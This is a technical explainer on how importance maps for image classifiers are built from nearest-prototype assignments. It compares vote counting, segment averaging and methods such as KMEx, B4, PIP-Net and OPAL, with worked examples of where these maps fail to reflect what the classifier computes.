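# Image importance maps from nearest-prototype assignments: how they are made and how reliable they are

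## What does a map of nearest prototypes show?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as 200 species of bird. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behavior comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training rather than from written rules, so the scores come without reasons. Researchers therefore make maps that mark which parts of a picture mattered for a score. To make a map of nearest prototypes, a program instead compares the network's internal description of each part of the picture with a stored set of typical patterns, called prototypes, and colors each part by the pattern it resembles most. This divides the picture into regions, often along lines a person would also have chosen. The regions are useful, but they don't by themselves show what mattered for the prediction, and seeing why requires following a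 picture through the network.

### From a photograph to a class score

*Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) uses the example of a red-bellied woodpecker photograph from CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Its network is a ResNet-34, a convolutional network with 34 layers of learned weights. If the photograph measures 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, the network receives 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, green and blue value. A convolutional layer slides a small window of learned weights across the numbers it receives and computes new numbers at each place. Over many layers, the grid becomes coarser and the list of numbers at each place becomes longer, until the grid has 7 by 7 cells. Each cell is called a position and has a feature vector of 512 numbers. The part of the network that computes these vectors from the photograph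 is called the backbone.

The network then averages the 49 feature vectors into one, and a linear classifier scores each class by taking the dot product of that average with the class's weight vector. The networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the ResNet family, end the same way but have 1,000 outputs instead of the bird network's 200. Finally, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

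Write hᵣ for the feature vector at position r and cⱼ for the weights of class j. Leaving aside a constant for each class, the score is

score of class j = (average of the hᵣ) · cⱼ = average of the (hᵣ · cⱼ).

The woodpecker score is the same whether the averaging or the multiplying comes first, so it is the mean of 49 local scores, one for each position. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) drew these local scores as a heat map over the picture, a method they called class activation mapping. Each class has its own map. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlights the flat part below.

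When the 7×7 grid is stretched over the photograph, each position covers a tile of 32 by 32 pixels. The feature vector at that position can depend on a much larger area, called its receptive field. Each layer widens this field by its window size minus one, multiplied by the step sizes of all the layers before it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a width of 483 pixels for the 50-layer ResNet. With the step size and padding they list, the receptive field of every one of the 49 positions includes the whole photograph. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a pixel's influence falls off from the center of the field in a roughly bell-shaped curve, and that the pixels with a noticeable influence fill only a fraction of the field. A feature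 vector therefore mostly reflects the pixels in and around its tile, though distant pixels can also affect it.

### Prototypes, assignments and segments

A prototype is a reference vector in the same space as the feature vectors, and it represents a pattern that recurs in the training images, such as a streaked wing or bark. Boubekki and Clemmensen find prototypes by running k-means, a standard clustering method, separately for each species. K-means starts with guessed cluster centers, assigns each vector to its nearest center, moves each center to the mean of its assigned vectors, and repeats these two steps until little changes. The final centers, or centroids, are the prototypes. Boubekki and Clemmensen keep ten per species, or 2,000 in all.

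Assignment then labels each position with its nearest prototype:

label of position r = the k for which ‖hᵣ − pₖ‖ is smallest.

Here pₖ is the k-th prototype and the double bars mean straight-line distance in 512 dimensions. The rule gives every position the label of its nearest prototype, even if that part of the photograph is unlike anything in the training set, and the label alone doesn't show how poor the match was.

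The 49 labels together form the assignment map, a coarse segmentation of the picture. All positions that share a label make up one segment, whether or not they touch. In *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) show segments made of separate pieces, such as scattered patches of background around a bird or the two lungs in a chest X-ray. To help readers interpret a label, they display the training patches closest to its prototype.

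Some networks are also designed around prototypes. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) presented in *This Looks Like That*. Each of its prototypes is the feature vector of a training patch. ProtoPNet compares each prototype with every position in the image, which gives a similarity map of 49 values, and only the highest value goes into the class score. An assignment map instead records only the nearest prototype at each position, so a prototype can reach its highest similarity at a position labelled with a different prototype that is even closer. Evidence about ProtoPNet's maps therefore does not necessarily apply to maps built from k-means labels.

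### What an attribution map claims

An attribution map scores each pixel or region by its importance to one output of one model. Unless the person presenting the map names both the output and the model, it is unclear what the scores mean. The dome and the palace show why naming the output matters.

In *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) keep the backbone of a trained network, discard its linear classifier, and predict the class of the k-means prototype nearest to the averaged feature vector. They say this conversion produces a different model. It may give the same answer as the original for the woodpecker, but it computes that answer differently, so an explanation of one model does not explain the other. The same is true when a class score comes from counting labels, with one vote per position.

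Even with the model and output settled, we still have to choose what to compare the picture with. Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a small example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. A model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, so its output is 1. Measured against a starting point of (0, 0), a standard method gives each input half the credit. Measured against (1, 0), the second input gets all of it, since only that input changed, and neither answer contains an error. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods over four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

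Most of the methods that compete with prototype maps fall into three families.

Gradient methods use the rate at which the class score changes when a pixel or an internal value changes slightly. *Grad-CAM* (2016) applies this to the last feature grid. For each of the 512 entries of the feature vector, it averages the gradient of the chosen class score over all positions. It then adds up the 512 grids, weighted by those averages, and usually sets negative totals to zero. In a network that ends in averaging and a linear classifier, this amounts to the class activation map. A gradient can be small even when the input has a large effect on the output, which Sarpong and Commey illustrate with the function 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ. Going from x = 0 to x = 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a method that relies on that slope assigns the input almost no importance. Integrated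 Gradients avoids this problem by adding up slopes along a path from a reference picture to the real one.

Relevance propagation passes the class score backward from the output to the pixels. At each layer, a unit passes its share of the score to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, and the total stays the same throughout.

Perturbation methods change the picture and run the network again. Occlusion covers a patch and records the drop in the score. RISE hides random parts of the picture many times and gives each pixel the average score of the versions in which it stayed visible. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, give each region the average change in score it makes over every order in which the regions could be added to an empty picture. For 49 regions, the exact calculation needs 2⁴⁹ runs of the network, more than 500 trillion, so in practice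 programs estimate the values by sampling. Perturbation methods measure effects directly, but on pictures with holes or gray squares, and a score may fall partly because the network wasn't trained on such pictures.

### A match is not yet a reason

Nearest-prototype maps invite a confusion between three things: where a pattern matched, which pixels produced the match, and whether the match changed the prediction.

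An assignment map shows only where each prototype is the nearest one. It doesn't show how a position affects the prediction, as an invented example with feature vectors of two numbers illustrates. Suppose the prototype for bark is (0, 4) and the one for a red crown is (3, 0). A position with the feature vector (0, 5) is at distance 1 from bark and about 5.8 from red crown, so it gets the label "bark". If the woodpecker weights are (1, 0), this position adds nothing to the woodpecker score. With weights of (0, 1) its local score would be 5, and with (0, −1) it would be −5, but the label would still be "bark".

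Boubekki, Fadel and Mair point out that retraining only the classifier leaves their maps unchanged, so such a map cannot, by itself, show what mattered to the classifier. They also trained a separate classifier, a random forest, on only the proportion of each label in a bird photograph. One version reached 66.0% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for the original network. This is good evidence that the labels carry information about the species, but it does not show whether the original classifier relied on that information.

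Recent work therefore tends to add importance as a separate step. Boubekki and Clemmensen give each photograph two maps, a segmentation and a feature importance map that draws on the linear classifier. In *Why Does It Look There?*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) mostly study handwritten digits. They sort feature vectors into 32 k-means clusters, then compute a Grad-CAM map. A cluster label's importance in a picture is the mean Grad-CAM value over the positions with that label. Any doubts about Grad-CAM also apply to this number, but its source is clear.

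ProtoPNet uses the matches to make its prediction, but the strength of a match is still different from its effect on the prediction. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow has a best similarity of 3.954 to a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 to a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. With those weights, the Brewer's match would add 1.447 to the Brewer's score and subtract about 0.72 from the clay-colored score. Training later adjusts the weights, so these amounts would differ in the finished network. A score can also change without changing which class scores highest.

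Chen and colleagues enlarge the similarity map to the size of the photograph to mark the position of the match. Because the receptive field is wide, pixels well outside the marked area may also have contributed to the match. To identify the contributing pixels, Gautam and colleagues instead use a form of relevance propagation that works back from the prototype's similarity to the pixels.

### Faithfulness, overlap and appeal

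A map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, gives a strict definition, under which the explanation should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no other region. Faithfulness cannot be judged from the map's appearance. Sarpong and Commey recall a well-known experiment on guided backpropagation, a gradient method that produces crisp, attractive maps. Researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random values, and the maps looked much the same as before. Maps that change so little when the weights are randomized are poor evidence about the model.

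Overlap with the object is a more reasonable criterion, but it also misleads, though less obviously. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish three kinds of brain tumor in MRI slices from 233 patients. They compared ordinary training with training that included an extra term, which pushed the Grad-CAM maps of a slice and its transformed copy to agree. With the extra term, the brightest point of the map lay inside the tumor in 36% of slices, up from 27%. Faithfulness tests, which alter the image and measure the change in the class score, showed no such clear gain. A deletion test, which removes pixels in order of claimed importance, came out slightly worse (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better), a test that restores pixels came out slightly better, and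 a third stayed about the same. These small differences mean little, because the experiment covers only one dataset and one random seed, but the results are enough to show that better overlap does not imply better faithfulness.

Both networks classified over 94% of the pituitary tumor slices correctly, yet the map's brightest point fell inside the tumor in fewer than 13%. The maps may misrepresent the networks, or they may be accurate and the networks use something other than the tumor. The second explanation is quite possible, because earlier work had shown that the tumor type in this collection can be predicted from the rest of the image. Overlap with the tumor cannot distinguish the two cases, because even a faithful map should miss the tumor if the network doesn't use it.

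High overlap can come from position alone. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) moved a map's box without changing its size. For enlarged hearts, a box in a fixed position scored 100%, since the heart is always in much the same place. Qiu also multiplied a class activation map by a map of how unusual each patch looked, which came from a network trained without disease labels. The product matched radiologists' boxes better under strict overlap, though Qiu had tuned the design on those same boxes. Of the three maps compared, the product agreed least with how the classifier's score changed when parts of the image were covered.

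Both studies concern class activation and gradient maps, but the risk is at least as great for nearest-prototype maps, which are tidy segmentations. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair compared their maps with older ones by asking how recognizable the scene was and whether similar but separate regions shared a label. Those are reasonable tests of what the backbone encodes, but replacing the classifier's weights with random ones would not change the results.

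## How do nearest-prototype labels produce a class score and a map?

An assignment map can't explain the linear classifier's decisions, but a program can instead predict the class from the labels alone. A map of the labels then shows what went into the prediction. This approach starts from KMEx (K-Means Explainer), a conversion by Gautam and colleagues.

KMEx leaves the backbone unchanged and runs k-means separately for each class, on the averaged feature vectors of that class's training pictures. Each resulting prototype belongs to the class whose pictures produced it, and KMEx assigns a new picture to the class of the prototype nearest to its averaged feature vector.

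Replacing the linear classifier in this way hardly changes the accuracy. On seven datasets, Gautam and colleagues found that KMEx's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of that of the ResNet-34 it came from, usually with only five prototypes per class. This is probably because training has already pushed the class averages apart, which also separates the cluster centers. The choice of clustering method matters more. With bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits the data in two, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 85.3% to 51.1%.

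K-means centroids make better prototypes than the network's own class weight vectors, which lie far from the data. Boubekki and Clemmensen point out that an ordinary network already has the form of a prototype model, with each class's weight vector as its only prototype and the dot product as the measure of similarity. On the bird photographs, the cosine between a species' weight vector and the averaged features of its own pictures was 0.51 on average, where 1 would mean the same direction. A single k-means centroid per species reached 0.93. A weight vector only has to separate its class from the others, so it can point in a direction where no picture lies.

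### One label per position

KMEx gives one label to a whole picture, so it produces no map. In an appendix, Gautam and colleagues present a preliminary version that works by position. This patch version of KMEx runs k-means on the feature vectors of single positions, again class by class, just before the network would average them. For a new picture, it finds the nearest prototype at each of the 49 positions and predicts the class those prototypes most often belong to. They call this a majority vote, but with 200 species the winner rarely needs a majority. Ten votes can be enough, and at least 151 species get none.

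Let vᵣ(c) be 1 if the prototype nearest to position r belongs to class c, and 0 otherwise. With R positions, the score is

score of class c = (v₁(c) + v₂(c) + … + v_R(c)) / R.

The score for class c is the share of positions whose nearest prototype belongs to c. The vote map for class c puts vᵣ(c)/R in each cell, where vᵣ(c) is 1 if the nearest prototype at position r belongs to c and 0 otherwise, and R is the number of positions. The cells therefore add up to exactly the class score. If 14 of the 49 positions are nearest to woodpecker prototypes, the woodpecker score is 14/49, or about 0.29, and the map has 14 cells with a value of 1/49 and 35 cells with a value of 0.

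On the grid, the cells' votes add up exactly to the vote model's class score. This isn't true of the linear classifier, which computes a different score from the same feature vectors. A program can spread each cell's vote over the 1,024 pixels of its tile without changing the total, but some of the pixels that produced the label may lie outside the tile.

Prototypes can only vote for a class if each one belongs to a class. Li and colleagues cluster the feature vectors of all classes together, so their labels can't be counted this way. Clustering each class separately gives every prototype a class, but every training patch then takes on the label of its whole picture. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) warn about this in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, which describes a similar system for endoscopy images. The system labels 196 patches per picture and classifies the picture as abnormal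 if at least half of them are abnormal. Healthy tissue in an abnormal picture is clustered as abnormal, so an "abnormal" prototype may describe the area around a lesion. In the same way, a patch of water can become a duck prototype, and Gautam and colleagues found background among their bird prototypes.

### What counting discards

A count can disagree with a linear classifier, as an example with a four-position image and two classes shows. The class weights are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, and each class has one prototype equal to its weights. The program scales every feature vector to length 1 before looking for the nearest prototype.

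| Position | Feature vector | Local score for A | Local score for B | Scaled vector | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 0) | 6 | 0 | (1, 0) | A |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | (0, 1) | B |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | (0, 1) | B |
| 4 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | (0.45, 0.89) | B |
| Class score | | 1.75 | 1.5 | | A 0.25, B 0.75 |

The linear classifier predicts A, but the vote count predicts B. Position 1 contributes 6 of the 7 units in the sum that is averaged for A, but it gets only one vote, like every other position. Changing its feature vector to (60, 0) would raise A's linear score to 15.25 but leave the vote count at 1 for A and 3 for B.

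The result changes because of the order of the steps, not because of the prototypes, which are identical to the class weights. Multiplying by class weights gives the same score before or after averaging, but choosing the nearest prototype before averaging can give a different winner than choosing it afterward. With these prototypes, KMEx for whole pictures would also predict A, because the average feature vector (1.75, 1.5) is at distance 1.68 from A's prototype and 1.82 from B's.

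Counting discards the margin as well as the length of the feature vector. Position 4 would still give B a full vote if its feature vector were (1.9, 2), almost midway between the two prototypes. Counting also discards evidence against a class, because the lowest possible vote is zero, whereas a linear classifier can give a position a negative local score.

The count also depends heavily on how much of the image the object covers. If a bird covers eight of the 49 positions, the other 41 votes come from its surroundings. Those votes do little harm if they are spread over many species, but they can decide the prediction if most go to one species that often appears against the same background.

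A class total doesn't show which prototypes produced it. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair trained a random forest on label proportions, and it could use this detail. For example, it could treat a label from one sparrow species as evidence for another. With labels from only the last block of layers, the forest reached 61.6% on the bird photographs, compared with 56.8% for the ResNet-50 that supplied the features. They don't report a plain count for the same network, so the benefit of the extra detail is unknown. A drawback of the forest is that its output isn't a sum over positions, so no vote map adds up to it.

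### How accurate is the count?

On the bird photographs, patch KMEx was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% for KMEx on whole pictures and 78.6% for the original ResNet-34. Gautam and colleagues call the drop unsurprising because labelling patches is a harder task. That seems right, since many patches of a bird photograph show too little for even an expert to identify the species.

Boubekki and Clemmensen's later version does better. It is called B4 because it uses the output of the fourth and last block of a ResNet-34. B4 scales the feature vector at each position to unit length, clusters the vectors separately for each class, and assigns each position to its nearest prototype. A class's score is the number of positions assigned to any of its prototypes, divided by the number of prototypes it has. The division doesn't affect the ranking if every class has the same number of prototypes,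 but otherwise it would penalize classes with more. Because the score combines all of a class's prototypes, a class can win even if the most common single prototype belongs to another class.

The test accuracies below are averaged over five runs. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and STL-10 contains photographs of ten classes of animals and vehicles.

| Model | MNIST | STL-10 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
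| Original network | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| KMEx, whole pictures | 99.4% | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| B4, by position | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |

Boubekki and Clemmensen conclude that B4 matches the original network. It does on MNIST and nearly does on STL-10, but it is 3.9 points behind on the bird images.

The first two datasets may also be weak tests of counting. Boubekki and Clemmensen say they follow the training procedure of Gautam and colleagues, who used digits of 32 by 32 pixels and STL-10 pictures of 96 by 96. A standard ResNet-34 shrinks a picture 32-fold in each direction. If Boubekki and Clemmensen kept these sizes, the last grid would have one position for a digit and nine for an STL-10 picture. With one position there is nothing to count, so B4 would be almost the same model as KMEx. The bird photographs, with 49 positions, would then be the only demanding test of the three.

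On those photographs, patch KMEx lost 8.6 points against its network and B4 lost 3.9, although both use a ResNet-34, ten prototypes per species and a count over positions. The most visible difference is the scaling to unit length, which Gautam and colleagues don't mention for their patch version. Scaling can matter because the squared distance between a feature vector h and a prototype p is

‖h − p‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖p‖² − 2 h·p.

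The first term is the same for every prototype. If h is short, the last term is small, and the length of the prototype largely determines which one is nearest. Suppose A's prototype is (3, 0) and B's is (0, 0.5). The feature vector (0.6, 0.1) points in nearly the same direction as A's prototype, but its distance is 2.40 from A's prototype and only 0.72 from B's, so B gets the vote. If all three vectors are first scaled to unit length, A gets the vote. Without scaling, positions with weak features may tend to be assigned to species with short prototypes.

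Some indirect evidence suggests that scaling helps. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair ran their random forest experiment with and without it, using the last two blocks of a ResNet-50. Scaling raised accuracy on STL-10 from 88.3% to 90.0% and made almost no difference on MNIST. But with two blocks, scaling also keeps one from outweighing the other, which isn't an issue for B4. They also didn't repeat the test on birds.

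Other explanations are possible. Gautam and colleagues cite the 2010 edition of the bird collection, with 6,000 photographs, while Boubekki and Clemmensen cite the 2011 edition, which has nearly twice as many. The STL-10 results, 91.8% in the earlier paper and 86.1% in the later one, show that the networks differ too. Running patch KMEx with and without scaling on a single network would settle the question, but neither paper reports this.

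### Visual words, an earlier form of the same idea

Before neural networks became the standard method for image classification, many systems worked by assigning patches to prototypes. A bag-of-visual-words classifier describes each of many small regions of an image with a list of numbers that captures features such as shape and texture. K-means groups the descriptions from the training images into clusters, and the cluster centers are the prototypes, called visual words. The program then matches each region to one or more visual words and combines the matches into a histogram, which it passes to a classifier such as a support vector machine.

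Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, traced the score of such a classifier back to the pixels. They first divided the score among the words. A support vector machine compares histograms using a function called a kernel. If the kernel is a sum with one term per word, the score can be divided exactly, with the classifier's constant term split equally among the words. For other smooth kernels, they used a linear approximation, so the shares only approximately add up to the score.

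The next step divides each word's share among the regions. If R_d is the share of word d and m_d(l) is the strength with which region l matches that word, then

relevance of region l = sum over words d of R_d × m_d(l) / (total of m_d over all regions).

Each region finally spreads its relevance evenly over the pixels it covers.

The vote map is the special case of this formula in which every region matches only its nearest word, with strength 1, and a class score is the share of regions whose word belongs to the class. A word that occurs n times then contributes n/R to its class's score. The formula divides this among the n regions, so each region gets 1/R, which is the value of its cell in the vote map. Bach and colleagues credit earlier researchers with an exact decomposition for nearest-word matching and one particular kernel.

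In their general version, the regions' relevances can also add up exactly to the score without marking meaningful locations. With some kernels, a word that is missing from the picture can still change the score. A missing word has no location, so to keep the total right, Bach and colleagues divide its relevance equally among all regions. If the absence of wheels lowers the score for "car" by 0.5 and the picture has 100 regions, every region gets −0.005, including those in the sky. Vote maps avoid this problem because a prototype that labels no position adds nothing to the score.

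The older systems are easier to map in one respect. They compute each region's description only from the pixels in that region, so the last step can't misplace relevance by more than the region's width. This limit isn't guaranteed for a deep network's feature vector.

### Graded labels and other ways to combine them

Several newer methods keep some of the information that a hard label discards. How they combine the positions mostly determines whether they still have a map that adds up to the class score.

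The smallest change is to let each patch split its vote among classes. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) describes a classifier that finds the 20 most similar training patches for each patch of a new picture. It weights the classes of those training patches by similarity to get a probability for every class, so a patch might give 0.7 of its vote to one species and 0.3 to another. The classifier then combines the probabilities from all patches, with weights based on either the network's attention to each patch or how decisive the patch's probabilities are. If the picture's score for a class is the weighted sum of the patch probabilities, a map of those weighted probabilities adds up exactly to the score. This method requires storing a large set of training patches instead of a few prototypes per class.

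Vasilakakis and Iakovidis offer some evidence that grading helps. They classify each patch by its similarity to all prototypes of each class and then count patches as before, so the share of abnormal patches is still an exact sum over the grid. With a network trained on endoscopy images, their method performed as well as or better than a nearest-neighbor classifier that used prototypes and the same count.

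*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) combines the positions differently. Each entry of the feature vector at a position stands for one prototype. A softmax turns these entries into shares that add up to one, and training pushes the shares toward a single prototype per position. For each prototype, PIP-Net keeps only the highest share anywhere in the picture. It multiplies this share by a class weight that is never negative, then adds up the products to get the class score.

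The map still adds up to the class score if each product goes in the cell where the highest share occurred. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper on chest X-rays, describes PIP-Net explanations this way. But a heat map of all the shares does not add up to the score, because shares below the maximum do not directly affect it.

Taking the maximum also removes the dependence on area, so thirty positions of sky count no more than one, and two eyes count no more than one eye. In the four-position example, both prototypes occur, so with hard labels and equal weights the vote of 1 to 3 would become a tie. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that PIP-Net may not suit tasks where the classes differ only in how many times a prototype occurs.

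PIP-Net reached 82.0% on the birds with a ResNet-50 and 84.3% with ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional network. Both figures are higher than B4's, but the backbones differ and PIP-Net trains its backbone further, so they don't show that taking the maximum works better than counting. Results for the same model also vary widely between papers. Nauta and colleagues list ProtoPNet at 79.2% on the birds, whereas Boubekki and Clemmensen got 66.4% when they trained it themselves.

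*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) combines nearest-prototype assignment with PIP-Net's scoring. It keeps the backbone frozen and learns a codebook, a list of prototypes shared by all classes, typically with ten times as many prototypes as classes. While learning the codebook, it assigns each feature vector to the prototype closest in direction and moves that prototype toward the vector, much as in k-means. To predict, however, it replaces the hard assignment with a steep softmax, takes each prototype's maximum over the image, and computes a weighted sum of these maxima for each class, using non-negative weights.

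ProtoQuant's map therefore adds up to the class score under the same condition as PIP-Net's, with each contribution placed at the position of its maximum. An assignment map made from the codebook would look similar but wouldn't show these contributions, because the score doesn't depend on how many positions share a label. With a ResNet-50, ProtoQuant reached 82.5% accuracy on the birds, compared with 84.5% for the ordinary network.

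The sum breaks down in OPAL, which Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, train from start to finish with a fixed number of prototypes per class. OPAL also applies a softmax across all prototypes at each position and keeps each prototype's maximum. But it then scales the list of maxima to unit length, giving a vector z, and compares z with a fixed unit vector for each class, a_c. The class score is the negative distance between the two:

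score of class c = −‖z − a_c‖ = −√(2 − 2 z·a_c).

The dot product z·a_c is a sum over the class's own prototypes, so each prototype has a definite share of it. Because of the square root, these shares don't add up to the score. For example, raising the dot product from 0 to 0.25 raises the score by 0.19, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the score by 0.29. The scaling also means that a stronger match with another class's prototype shrinks all the other entries of z. A map can show values that add up to the dot product, which ranks the classes in the same order as the score, but not values that add up to the score itself. OPAL's marked patches do show where its maxima came from.

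All the methods so far assign every position to a prototype, even if none fits well. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) instead selects positions for the members of each prototype, and can leave a position unused. The members are a set of 4 to 12 vectors, which might describe parts of the horns or neck. The backbone is a frozen vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches, here a 14 by 14 grid, and computes a feature vector for each.

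The matching uses one round of Sinkhorn normalization. The program first spreads each member's weight over the positions most similar to it. Where several members have weight on the same position, the program reduces their weights there, so that two members don't both match the clearer of two horns. It also multiplies each member's weight by a gate that depends on the member's highest similarity to any position in the picture. With the initial settings, the gate is 0.95 when the highest similarity is 0.5, and 0.27 when it is 0.1. A member for a missing horn therefore adds little, but the program still counts it when averaging over the set.

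Let T be the weight that member k gives to position n after these steps, and s their similarity. A prototype's activation is the sum of T × s over all positions, averaged over its members, and the class score is a sum of activations with non-negative weights and no constant term. Boneh Shitrit and colleagues point out that the score is thus an exact sum over prototypes. Because every activation is itself a sum over positions, the same terms can be grouped by position:

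contribution of position n to class c = sum over prototypes of (class weight / number of members) × (sum over members of T × s).

These contributions form a map that adds up exactly to the class score, although changing one position can alter the weights at all the others. Each published heat map covers a single prototype and is scaled to its own peak, so its colors show relative strength within that map and can't be added up to the class score.

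## How can the labels be weighted and the map made finer?

Counting votes gives every position the same weight. Boubekki and Clemmensen therefore draw a second map beside the assignment map, with values from the network's original linear classifier. In this map, the labels determine which positions share a value instead of determining the class, and they add detail that a 7×7 grid is too coarse to show.

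### Weights from the classifier

The map is possible because a class score is the average of the local scores h · c, where h is the feature vector at a position and c holds the class weights. The weights are the same at every position, so applying them before or after averaging gives the same score. This holds for the score before the softmax, but not for the final probability. It also fails if the network takes the maximum of each feature across positions instead of the mean, or applies more nonlinear layers after averaging.

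Most linear classifiers also add a constant to each class's score, and the constant belongs to no position. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it hardly affected accuracy. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which maps the output of linear classifiers for concepts such as "car", spreads the constant equally over the map so that the map sums to the full output. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) leaves it out, on the grounds that a constant is not visual evidence. This choice can change how a map looks. Suppose four positions have local scores of 6, 0, 0 and 1, and the class has a constant of −2. The class score is the average of the local scores plus the constant, or 1.75 − 2 = −0.25. Adding the constant to every position gives 4, −2, −2 and −1, which also average −0.25, but the two positions that contributed nothing and the one that slightly favored the class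 now look like evidence against it.

Boubekki and Clemmensen leave the constant out and divide each local score by the squared length of the class weights:

att(h, c) = (h · c) / ‖c‖².

The result is how many copies of c match the part of h that points along c. It equals 1 when h and c are the same. Within the map for one class, the division changes only the scale, because every position has the same divisor.

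The division matters more when comparing classes. Boubekki and Clemmensen introduce it so that readers can compare values across classes, but the classifier compares the undivided scores. Suppose class A has weights (1, 0), class B has weights (0, 2), and a position has the feature vector (3, 2). Its local scores are 3 for A and 4 for B, so it favors B, but its att values are 3 for A and 1 for B. Doubling a class's weights doubles its score and halves its att value. To see which class a position favors, a reader needs the plain dot products. The att values only show how far the feature vector extends in the direction of each class's weight vector, as a multiple of that weight vector's length.

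That unit is also somewhat odd. Class weight vectors lie far from the data, so a value of 1 doesn't mean that a position looks like a typical part of a woodpecker. *ConEx* (2026), which maps concepts rather than classes, takes its unit from data. It divides each concept's map by the highest activation of the centroid of that concept's positive examples, so a value near 1 means a match about as strong as the centroid's own peak. A class map could use a similar unit, but it still wouldn't show which class wins.

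### One value per segment

The program uses the labels when it replaces each position's value with the average over its segment. The four-position example from the vote count shows the effect. Each class's weight vector has length 1 in that example, so the att values equal the local scores.

| Position | Label | Local score for A | Segment average for A | Local score for B | Segment average for B |
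|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Averaging the scores within a segment preserves their total. If the scores of n positions add up to S, each position gets S/n, and the new scores also add up to S. The map for A therefore still averages 7/4 = 1.75, which is the classifier's score for A. The length of the feature vector also affects the map again, so position 1 regains the large share it lost under the vote count.

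Averaging removes the differences within a segment. Position 4 contributed 1 unit to A and positions 2 and 3 contributed nothing, yet all three now show 1/3. The loss is worse when scores have opposite signs. If one position in a two-position segment scores 5 and the other −5, both become 0, and the map hides strong evidence both for and against the class.

Averaging can also spread a score to distant parts of the image, since a segment can consist of separate pieces. If bark near the woodpecker's feet scores 3 and a similar piece of bark in the far corner scores 0, both get 1.5, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the corner mattered to the classifier. Averaging each connected piece separately would avoid this, but then two pieces with the same label could have different values, and the map would no longer give one importance per pattern.

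The size of these errors depends on the number of labels. A map with only one label would show the picture's average value at every position, while averaging would change nothing if every position had a different label. Boubekki and Clemmensen use ten prototypes per bird species and five per class for digits and STL-10, and a picture can also match prototypes of other classes, so most maps fall between these extremes.

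A segment map can show totals instead of averages, and the two are easy to confuse. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* computes one contribution per segment and assigns that full value to every pixel in it. In the example, positions 2 to 4 would each show 1 for class A instead of 1/3, and the map would add up to 9 instead of 7. Large segments look more important than they are if a reader judges by the amount of color. The map also sets negative contributions to zero, unless no segment has a positive one. It can be used to rank segments but not to break down the score.

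### Two classifiers in one explanation

Boubekki and Clemmensen show the assignment map and the importance map side by side, with red for high importance and blue for low. The maps belong to different classifiers, although they look like parts of one explanation. The importance map describes the original linear classifier, and the assignment map shows the labels that a vote-count classifier uses, which can predict a different class.

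In the four-position example, the linear classifier predicts A and the vote count predicts B. A reader would see a picture labelled mostly B next to an importance map that explains why the network chose A. Neither map is wrong, but the labels don't explain the network's answer. Position 4 is labelled B, yet it contributed one unit of evidence for A to the linear classifier.

Reporting both predictions with every pair of maps would therefore help. If the predictions agree, a reader can at least name the segments after their classes without contradicting the network. Otherwise, the labels are useful only as names for groups of similar positions.

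### Detail from earlier layers

Segment averaging on a 7×7 grid simplifies the map but doesn't make it finer. Zhou and colleagues made their maps finer by removing the last layers of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, and adding one new convolutional layer, which raised the grid from 7×7 to 14×14. After retraining, with five guesses allowed, the error in locating objects fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, while the error in naming them rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. This is a reasonable trade for finding objects, but it is a drawback for explaining an existing network, because the map describes the modified network instead of the original.

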